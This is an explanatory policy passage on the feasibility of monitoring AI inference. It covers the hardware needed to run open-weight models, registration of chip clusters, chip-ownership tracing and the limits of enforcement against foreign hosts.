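A single server can run a strong open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit on seven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. At $30,000 per GPU, the GPUs in an eight-GPU server cost about $240,000, which many medium-sized companies can afford. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly concludes that monitoring inference would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

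Smaller models don't need a data centre. Qwen3.8-27B takes about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably infeasible to bring all consumer hardware under an authority's control, but that controls on data-centre chips could still be worthwhile if consumer machines ran a model much more slowly. Slower speeds would limit a business trying to serve many customers from desktop computers, but would hardly matter to one person asking questions at home.

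Private company clusters are easier to reach because their owners are usually identifiable. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff isn't an inference provider, and China's rules exempt it. A government could instead require anyone with more than a certain number of AI chips to register. One of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, about the cluster size that matters here. Sales records would help to find the owners. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

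A foreign host can be open about what it serves and still be beyond the reach of US enforcement. A user in Ohio can send a prompt to a server in Singapore as easily as to one in Virginia. The US government could order American routers, app stores and payment companies not to deal with the host. Blocking the host's web addresses for the public would go further than the government's response to DeepSeek, which federal agencies blocked only on their own networks. China has restricted foreign AI services for years without eliminating unofficial resellers.
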